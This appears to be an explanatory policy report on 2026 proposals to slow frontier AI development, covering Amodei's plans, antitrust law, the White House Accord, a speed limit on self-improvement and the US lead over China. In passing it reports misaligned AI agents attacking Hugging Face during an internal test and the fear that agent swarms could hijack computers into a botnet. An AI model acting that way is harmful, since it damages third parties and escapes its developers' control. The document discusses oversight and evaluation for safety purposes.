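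The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, but not fake. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. By then his post had more than 115 million views.

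Two of Anthropic's safety leaders backed him publicly while remaining at the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, estimated a greater than 10 percent chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

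OpenAI responded to the changing mood on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules and promised that OpenAI would work with other labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support". He also endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support.

That record made some people sceptical. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told his followers that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reports that he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and elsewhere. But Lehane listed independent audits in Massachusetts among the measures OpenAI had supported. Both may be describing the same negotiations, since a company can support audits in principle and still fight over a particular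 bill.

### Nine hours on 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that the labs "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the labs, then coordinating among democracies, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

Berkowitz (2026) lists the replies in order in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. An hour after the essay appeared, Musk, who had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown that year, wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed to the right path, though the details needed work. These four had founded or funded rival labs partly because they distrusted one another, but they now agreed on the direction, at least in public.

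Public pressure helps explain the timing. The midterm elections were less than two months away, data centres were unpopular, and members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that supporting restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by someone else. But Pachocki and Coxon had made their case earlier, and in June Anthropic had asked for the option to slow down, so the election can't explain the whole change.

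### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei had not signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and still thought that a pause "made little sense back then". He objected that researchers wouldn't have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out much deception or hacking, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

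By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had. Amodei thought even one or two extra years before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent them on alignment.

Two developments over the summer persuaded him that the time was needed now. AI was advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and METR's study of Anthropic later supported this view. He also thought a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that in six to 12 months such a swarm might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Milder incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere, so he urged every lab to act as if its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

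His argument about 2023 is stronger for alignment research than for the other goals of a pause. The labs didn't need more capable models to write the shared safety rules that the 2023 letter asked for, and three years later Amodei was still asking for common standards. By the time the models were worth studying, the labs also had investors, customers and enormous compute bills, all of which make slowing down harder.

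### Promises and endorsements

Much of the coverage treated 12 September as a joint decision to slow down, but the four men committed themselves to very different things.

| | Promised | Only endorsed or asked for |
|---|---|---|
| **Amodei (Anthropic)** | Outside evaluators inside the company, whatever its rivals do | Shared limits on the speed of progress |
| **Altman (OpenAI)** | Similar evaluators, with details to follow | Pacing the frontier, and a federal framework of safety standards |
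| **Musk (SpaceX)** | Nothing specific | Amodei's argument |
| **Hassabis (Google DeepMind)** | Nothing specific | The essay's general direction |

Evaluators can check whether a lab is keeping its promises, but letting them in doesn't slow the lab's work. Hassabis had stopped running DeepMind the month before, so his approval was not a commitment from Google. Three days earlier, Lehane had repeated the promise in OpenAI's safety framework to slow or stop work on any system the company couldn't adequately safeguard.

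Altman also announced that day that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because its safety work was unfinished. The delay would be a sacrifice if the company had otherwise been ready to list. But Nolan had reported on 9 September that the listing was already slipping towards 2027. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* gives commercial reasons for waiting, since OpenAI was still losing money and Anthropic's growth looked stronger. Whatever a company's reasons, staying private frees it from some pressure for quick results.

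### Regulatory capture, and who should decide

David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, suspected the labs of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. Late on 12 September he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or a political stunt before the election.

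Amodei had answered the same charge in August, writing that it "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" and that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that would slow frontier companies down (Fortune, 2026). Lehane also wanted the rules to cover only a handful of well-funded labs and leave startups alone. This answers the concern about small competitors, but the leading labs could still benefit from a limit on how fast they compete with one another. Amodei wrote that coordination would give them time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes a slowdown easier for them to accept, but it's also what companies in an ordinary cartel would want. Whether the public also gains depends on how dangerous the race is, which can't be judged from the labs' motives.

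Dave Karpf, who has spent years criticizing technology executives' manifestos, argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the government should set the terms and that Amodei's proposals all suited Anthropic. He accepted that Amodei's concern was probably genuine, but noted that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

Karpf's best argument concerns the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf pointed out that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earned a fifth of what the staff beside them did, they would eventually apply for those jobs, and if the industry's funders paid them as much as the staff, they would hardly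 be independent. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

Karpf exaggerated in writing that Amodei wanted to trust the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei's essay called on governments to require evaluators at the other frontier companies. But until a government did so, the arrangement depended on Anthropic's goodwill. Sacks wanted the labs to prove themselves by acting alone, but Karpf wouldn't have trusted the result.

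### China, and stopping without permission

The Trump administration objected to a slowdown because of China. On 8 September, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." He thought nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists pushback from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, and reports that the White House had endorsed the race because it didn't want to lose America's edge.

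Sacks's allies could also point to Moonshot's Kimi K3. When it came out in July, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of one kind of programming and cost roughly 40 percent less, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

Amodei accepted part of this argument, writing that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed, because Chinese projects would otherwise get ahead. He thought that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" within that limit would give up little strategic advantage and might make development much safer. He compared a speed limit on self-improving AI to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Bessent rejected a pause, which Amodei hadn't proposed, so their positions were closer than they sounded.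 They still disagreed about whether China would ever accept a limit, and Berkowitz noted that nobody in China seemed to be reconsidering in the same way.

The labs could also, in theory, have slowed down at any time without asking anyone, as ABC News observed. Coxon urged researchers to stop telling themselves that "it's happening anyway" and to demand different conditions. Anthropic had argued in June that a lab that stopped alone would merely hand the lead to another, and most of the employees who commented on the petition seemed to agree.

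That is a good reason not to stop alone for a year, but a weaker reason to do nothing until governments act. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks that summer without losing its place, and two or three labs could try a longer slowdown together. Amodei thought some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Altman said OpenAI could address safety without waiting for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. By his account, at least, the labs could start with whatever the law already allowed, but Berkowitz noted that they had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant.

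## Plans for pacing the frontier and what has been done, July to December 2026

When lab employees asked in July for a way to pace AI development, nobody had settled what a lab would have to do, who would check that it complied, or whether competitors could legally agree to such limits. Over the next five months, Dario Amodei published two plans, President Trump signed an accord with the leaders of six companies, and Anthropic postponed training its next model. The labs also released their most capable models so far during this period.

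Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, frontier labs would admit outside evaluators. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance without checks. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China. Amodei doesn't expect the steps to happen strictly in order, and he thinks some may be much harder than others. He wants training to continue, but slowly enough for companies to align and safeguard each model and for outsiders to confirm that they have.

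### Evaluators inside the labs

An embedded evaluator works inside a lab with ongoing access like an employee's, while outside testers often see a nearly finished model for a short time before its release. Embedded evaluators would also examine how the lab trains its models, check whether it keeps its promises, and report incidents. Amodei names METR as an example of such a group.

Other agreements depend on evaluators, even though evaluators don't slow anything down themselves. In a stag hunt, a lab holds back only if it is confident enough that its rivals will. In 2022, OpenAI had no way to check a rumour that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. An evaluator inside Anthropic could have told OpenAI that the rumour was false, but only if the rules let evaluators speak to people outside the lab hosting them.

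Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Amodei wrote in November that it had begun working with them. In 11 weeks at the company that autumn, METR produced the best available estimate of how fast a lab is accelerating, but because of Anthropic's redactions, rival labs and legislators had to take METR's word for much of it. A law could partly solve this by letting evaluators report confidentially to a regulator, without the lab editing what they send.

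### What competitors may agree on

The second step raises an antitrust problem. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements between separate companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to competition. A company may slow down on its own, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with a rival to do so, even informally.

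If two labs agree to delay their next models by six months, their customers get worse products than competition would have given them. The labs could argue that the delay prevents a disaster, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Court held that companies can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. According to a contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of experts' replies, this decision arguably prevents agencies from accepting that safety benefits make up for lost competition.

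The risk therefore depends heavily on what the labs do together.

| What the labs do | Likely position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| One lab delays a model on its own | Lawful |
| Several labs ask Congress for a speed limit | Generally lawful, because competitors may petition the government together |
| Labs share safety methods or write testing standards | Often lawful if the cooperation is narrow, but courts can examine its effects |
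| Labs agree to delay models or limit research | Risky, even if the motive is safety |
| Labs obey a law that makes all of them wait | Lawful |

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Musk's SpaceX, on 18 September. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they used no leaked documents. They argue that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Before the lawsuit, Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Altman had said two days after Amodei that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the day after that Chris Lehane had confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk.

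Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers nationwide. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. According to Stan, they also don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

The plaintiffs may struggle to show that an agreement existed, since the four executives endorsed quite different things on 12 September. They may also struggle to show that any agreement made their subscriptions worse, since better models kept appearing. The suit could still discourage cooperation. Successful plaintiffs can collect three times their damages, and the labs have many millions of customers, so even a small chance of losing is a large financial risk.

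### Permission to coordinate

An agency could reassure the labs without a new law. The Department of Justice can state in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can give an advisory opinion. Customers could still sue in either case, so the labs would need an exemption from Congress for reliable protection against private lawsuits.

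Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, which goes beyond the narrow waiver Amodei had described. The headline indicates that the administration suspected them of trying to keep competitors out. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion, but he runs one of the two agencies whose cooperation the labs would need.

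Most of the Chamber's contributors also opposed an exemption, though many wanted the agencies to offer guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competition. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law gives the labs more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. This argument is plausible for incident reports and test methods, but it helps less with an agreement on the pace of development, the kind that would change the race.

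One contributor preferred to regulate AI development in advance. That would avoid the antitrust problem, because a lab that obeys a waiting period set by law isn't colluding with its competitors. It would also work in a prisoner's dilemma, where the labs can't trust an agreement that nobody enforces. By November, Amodei was asking for much the same kind of regulation.

### The White House Accord

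The Trump administration had meanwhile chosen a voluntary agreement. On 29 September the president met AI executives at the White House, and the leaders of six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start" and described what the companies had promised. Each company would have strong internal controls and ways to detect problems. It would review its own risks, then let outside auditors and evaluators examine its work. Its board of directors would independently review the auditors' reports.

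Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the Accord leaves room for later federal legislation. "Morally binding" means that companies risk their reputations if they break their promises. The Accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026) describes how companies set up their own safety controls and then submit them for review.

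A company could fulfill every duty Zuckerberg listed and still train its next model as quickly as its chips allowed. Board review may also be weaker than it sounds, as OpenAI's directors discovered when they tried to use their authority in 2023. The Accord's main achievement was getting companies that disagreed about the danger to accept outside audits in principle. These companies included Meta, whose chief executive hadn't joined the September calls for a slowdown. Amodei welcomed the Accord for recommending steps similar to his own evaluators.

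### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises its five principles in his newsletter.

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A lab assesses a frontier model whenever it starts training or using the model internally, and discloses serious incidents |
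| Testing and auditing | The government or licensed outsiders test models, and can block both releases and internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside each lab with access like that of employees |
| Speed limit | A lab waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one |
| Pacing | A lab may not train or deploy a model past certain levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match |

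These principles go well beyond the Accord. Most safety rules have focused on what happens before a company releases a model to the public, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. Testers who can stop internal training could act before such an attack. But they would need to be very confident in their tests, because a mistaken order to stop could cost a lab billions of dollars and put it behind its rivals.

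Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz quotes his view that complying with the law should not protect a company from liability when it fails to take reasonable care. These positions partly answer the charge of regulatory capture, since companies that write rules to protect themselves usually want protection from lawsuits and stricter state laws. The law could still favour the leading labs by making it harder for others to catch up.

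### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's proposed speed limit, the most original of the five, would legally require developers to wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve its successor. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though people working on safety and security may use it.

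The lab can continue its research during the wait by using its older models. How much time it loses depends on how much better the new model is at research. If the new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one does, then in a wait of *w* days the lab does what it could have done in *w*/*k* days with the new model, so it loses *w*(1 − 1/*k*) days.

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | Lost to a 14-day wait | Lost to a 90-day wait |
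|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 15 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 30 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 60 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 81 days |

The limit is therefore a small burden while AI improves gradually and a large one if each model makes research dramatically faster, which is sensible for a rule against runaway self-improvement. The length of the wait matters most in the extreme case. If every model could build a better successor in a few days, a 14-day wait would permit up to 26 generations a year, but a 90-day wait would permit only four. Anthropic's version would be far too short to prevent full recursive self-improvement, though a lab acting alone bears the full disadvantage of waiting.

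To enforce the limit, a regulator would need to know when a model became significantly more capable, when its training ended, and which model did which research afterwards. Benchmark scores could help identify the gain in capability, and a lab's computing records could help with the other two. Embedded evaluators are the obvious people to check those records, because outsiders can't see what a lab does with an unreleased model.

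A lab that wanted to evade the rule would have several options:

- It could improve its models in steps too small to count as significant. If the threshold were five points on a capability index, four increases of four points would avoid every wait.
- It could delay declaring a model finished and use unfinished versions for research.
- It could describe capability research as safety or security work. The two often overlap, since a tool that finds errors in a training program helps with both.
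- It could let the new model produce answers for permitted work, then train an older model on those answers and use that one for research.

A regulator could close the first gap by measuring progress from the last model that completed its wait, instead of from the previous update. Enforcing the line between safety and capability research is much harder. Banning all research use would remove the ambiguity, but it would prevent safety researchers from using their best AI assistant when they most need to study the new model.

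The rule would also need to cover rivals, because if a lab sold its new model to the public during the wait, competitors could use it for research immediately while the lab itself could not.

### How much of a lead the United States could spend

A US law wouldn't bind Chinese labs, so Amodei limits the slowdown to what the American lead allows. According to Parekh, he said in November that this lead was rarely more than six to 12 months. Nine months, the middle of that range, is also the lead in Bostrom's example, where a team spends six months on safety and stays three months ahead.

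If China advances at the normal American pace, the American labs can stop completely for six months before their lead falls from nine months to three. If they run at half speed, they lose half a month of lead every month, so they can continue for a year. Either way, they end up six months of normal progress behind where they would have been.

The result changes if China also slows down. Let *u* be the American pace and *c* the Chinese pace, both as fractions of the normal pace. The lead shrinks by *c* − *u* months each month, so using up six months of the lead takes 6/(*c* − *u*) months. American progress falls 1 − *u* months further behind schedule each month, for a total delay of 6(1 − *u*)/(*c* − *u*) months.

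| China's pace | American labs stop | American labs run at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 months' delay | 6 months' delay, spread over a year |
| A third slower, because of export controls | 9 months' delay | 18 months' delay, spread over three years |
| Half as fast, under an agreement | 12 months' delay | No limit, because the lead never shrinks |

The one-third reduction is only an illustration, but it shows why Amodei combines pacing with tighter export controls. If controls slow China's research, they add more time to a gradual American slowdown than to a complete stop. He supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose.

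The starting figure may be too high. Epoch AI found that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. With a four-month lead and the same three-month reserve, the United States could delay by only one month if China didn't slow down. A Chinese spy could eliminate that month too by stealing an American model.

Avi Parrack, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that this way of counting understates America's position. He thinks the real advantage is compute, where he puts the United States ahead by about nine to one. One leading American lab has perhaps 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, so Parrack estimates that the American lab's research is about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square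 root of 3.5. On that estimate, the American lab could run at 53 percent of its full pace and still keep up with the Chinese one, much like the last case in the table.

Parrack also argues that pacing may lose labs less time than it seems because hurrying causes setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A slower pace would also give American labs time to protect their models against theft.

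His argument depends on export controls continuing to work and on China being unable to make up the difference. He considers the possibility that China pools its compute while American labs stay separate. If America has nine times as much compute as China, a US lab with less than a ninth of the American total would have less than a pooled Chinese project. The largest American labs might still have more, but their lead would be much narrower than nine to one. The compute advantage also helps only if American labs choose to use part of it for research that keeps them ahead, so pacing would probably need a government to watch both sides closely.

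### Talking to China

If the United States and China agree to halve their pace, China stays behind for as long as the agreement lasts, as the last row of the table shows. Any agreement with China would face this problem. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept permanent second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. Such a threat might make an agreement more attractive than the alternative. It could also persuade Chinese leaders that the United States mainly wants to hold them back, which would give them less reason to trust inspections.

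A large American lead could survive Chinese cheating if inspectors caught it reasonably quickly. If both countries had agreed to run at half speed and China secretly returned to full speed, the American lead would shrink by half a month for each month of cheating. If inspectors took six months to notice, a nine-month lead would shrink to six months, and a three-month lead would disappear.

The United States and China took a much smaller step in September. During Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced plans for a hotline on which the two governments could report AI incidents to each other. Amodei welcomed it in a footnote to his November essay. But days after the visit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected wider cooperation despite the progress at the summit.

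If an American lab's AI agents broke into a Chinese government network, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack. A hotline could let the US government explain quickly. But a government can report only what it knows, and a lab may not know what its own agents have done, as was the case at first with OpenAI in July. Parrack notes that OpenAI has since warned more than 100 organisations about activity by misaligned agents. The hotline also can't verify a slowdown, because inspectors would need access to chips and computing records in both countries to do that.

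### Who else might decide

Amodei's proposals and several competing ones differ mainly in who could order a lab to stop. In June, before he called for a slowdown, he suggested in *Policy on the AI Exponential* a US regulator modelled on aviation safety, with the power to block releases. An aviation regulator decides whether a particular aircraft is safe to fly but doesn't limit how quickly the manufacturer designs the next one. A lab under such a regulator could still race internally, a gap his later speed limit addresses.

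Demis Hassabis favours a watchdog led by the United States. An American-led body could act faster than one that needed every country's consent, and most of the leading labs are American. But China would have little reason to accept its decisions, so on its own the body could slow development only as much as the American lead over China allows.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban the most advanced systems. Congress would decide once what to ban, and inspectors would check whether a system exceeded the limit. That check is simpler than judging whether safety has kept up with capability, and the ban would bind the labs whether or not they wanted to slow down. But a ban in the US alone would stop its work on these systems completely, and on the figures above, that would use up six months of lead in six months if China kept going.

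The AI Futures Project has a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. That is a delay of more than 13 years, longer than any plausible American lead, so other countries would have to hold back too, either by agreement or because they couldn't get the chips. The plan would also have to survive several changes of government. It would give researchers far more time than Amodei's one or two extra years. People who think alignment needs fundamentally new methods have good reason to ask for that much time, but those who trust careful engineering may see little use for most of it.

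Britain has proposed a lighter agreement with more members. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could bring them into the same negotiations. Principles of this kind don't limit how fast labs develop AI, but a shared duty to disclose incidents could produce reports for countries to share over the new hotline.

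### What the labs did after September

OpenAI had the most visible setbacks. Parrack lists a second forced pause in its training and a release it scrapped in late September over safety concerns. Both slowed the company, but they were responses to failures in its own systems and did not depend on what rivals did. OpenAI would probably have had to fix such failures even without a pacing plan.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers raised doubts about outside oversight. On 9 October the company announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company found that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak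 said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether the three researchers broke a reasonable rule. A lab has to keep some secrets even from people it trusts, and METR was examining the most sensitive incidents in OpenAI's history. But evaluators learn much from what employees volunteer. The researchers feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. If so, evaluators would have a harder job even with full access to the company's computers. A law on embedded evaluators would need to say what employees may tell them and protect employees who share that information.

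The releases continued in November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google released another Gemini 4 model within about ten days. On 5 November, four days before Fable 5.2 came out, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled with Amodei's calls to slow down. The releases show that the three labs didn't hold back nearly finished models for the sake of the common pace. They don't prove that the labs ignored their own appeals, since much of the work on these models presumably predated September.

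Anthropic changed course on 30 November and delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Parekh reports that Anthropic wants to use the time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, and that Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models until it has better filters against misuse (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

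Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability researchers. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, often with help from its own models. Amodei called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It is substantial by the standards of this race, as six weeks is about half the average time a lab has held Epoch's record, which is just under three months. But it is very little compared with the extra year or two that he thinks would greatly reduce the danger. If the other American labs keep going, the delay won't shrink the US lead over China, but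 it also won't give the world six more weeks to reduce the danger.

The delay doesn't seem to have frightened investors. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, but rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh. One morning's trading can't show what a long slowdown would cost, and investors may have liked the prospect of legislation or lower spending on compute, but the rise doesn't support the usual argument that markets would punish any lab that waited. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) notes that the company was also under growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies.

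Lotz reports that OpenAI also called for guardrails. The company had paused and cancelled work earlier in the autumn, but the largest labs still had no public agreement to delay together.

### Whether anyone could measure a slowdown

Public test scores are a poor guide to the pace of research because they cover only models that outsiders can use. If Anthropic releases nothing for three months but keeps improving its internal models, it will appear to have slowed down. A lab that has stopped training could appear to speed up by releasing models it finished earlier.

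The scores are also too imprecise to show a modest change quickly. Epoch's record has risen by about 1.2 points a month since GPT-4. If the pace has recently doubled to 2.4 and a slowdown brought it back to 1.2, the record after three months would be 3.6 points lower than without the slowdown. That difference is barely larger than the three-point change in Epoch's estimate for GPT-6 Astra between September and October. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from about 1.3 to 3, even though it had private data on Anthropic's unreleased models.

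OpenAI has suggested a different measure, perplexity, and Amodei credited it with the idea in his November essay. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of eight, and better predictions lower the number. A lab can measure perplexity early in training. But the result depends on which text the lab uses and how it divides that text into tokens, and further training can make a model a much better agent without improving its predictions.

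Inputs are easier to count, and Parrack's version of pacing would cap the compute that labs spend on research while letting them keep serving customers. Auditors could check compliance from computing records, though they would have to catch labs that disguised research as serving customers. A cap would slow progress without stopping it. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, a threefold gain in compute and a threefold gain in methods multiply to ninefold progress. If compute stopped growing and methods improved as before, progress would be threefold a year, which is half the normal pace because it would take two years to reach ninefold. But if AI made methods improve twice as fast, they would improve ninefold in a year, and progress would return to its normal pace despite the cap.

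Delays are the hardest pacing measure to interpret, though they are the simplest to announce. If Anthropic says in January that it has begun training, the public can't check whether it would otherwise have been ready in November. Anthropic could also spend the six weeks using the new model's training chips to improve existing models. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, other models took up most of the freed capacity.

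Evaluators inside Anthropic could answer these questions by comparing the original schedule with the new one and tracking what happened to the chips and the people. They could also check how the company decides when to resume. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying he may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". If Anthropic told its evaluators in advance what progress it required, they could tell in January whether it had kept to its own standard.
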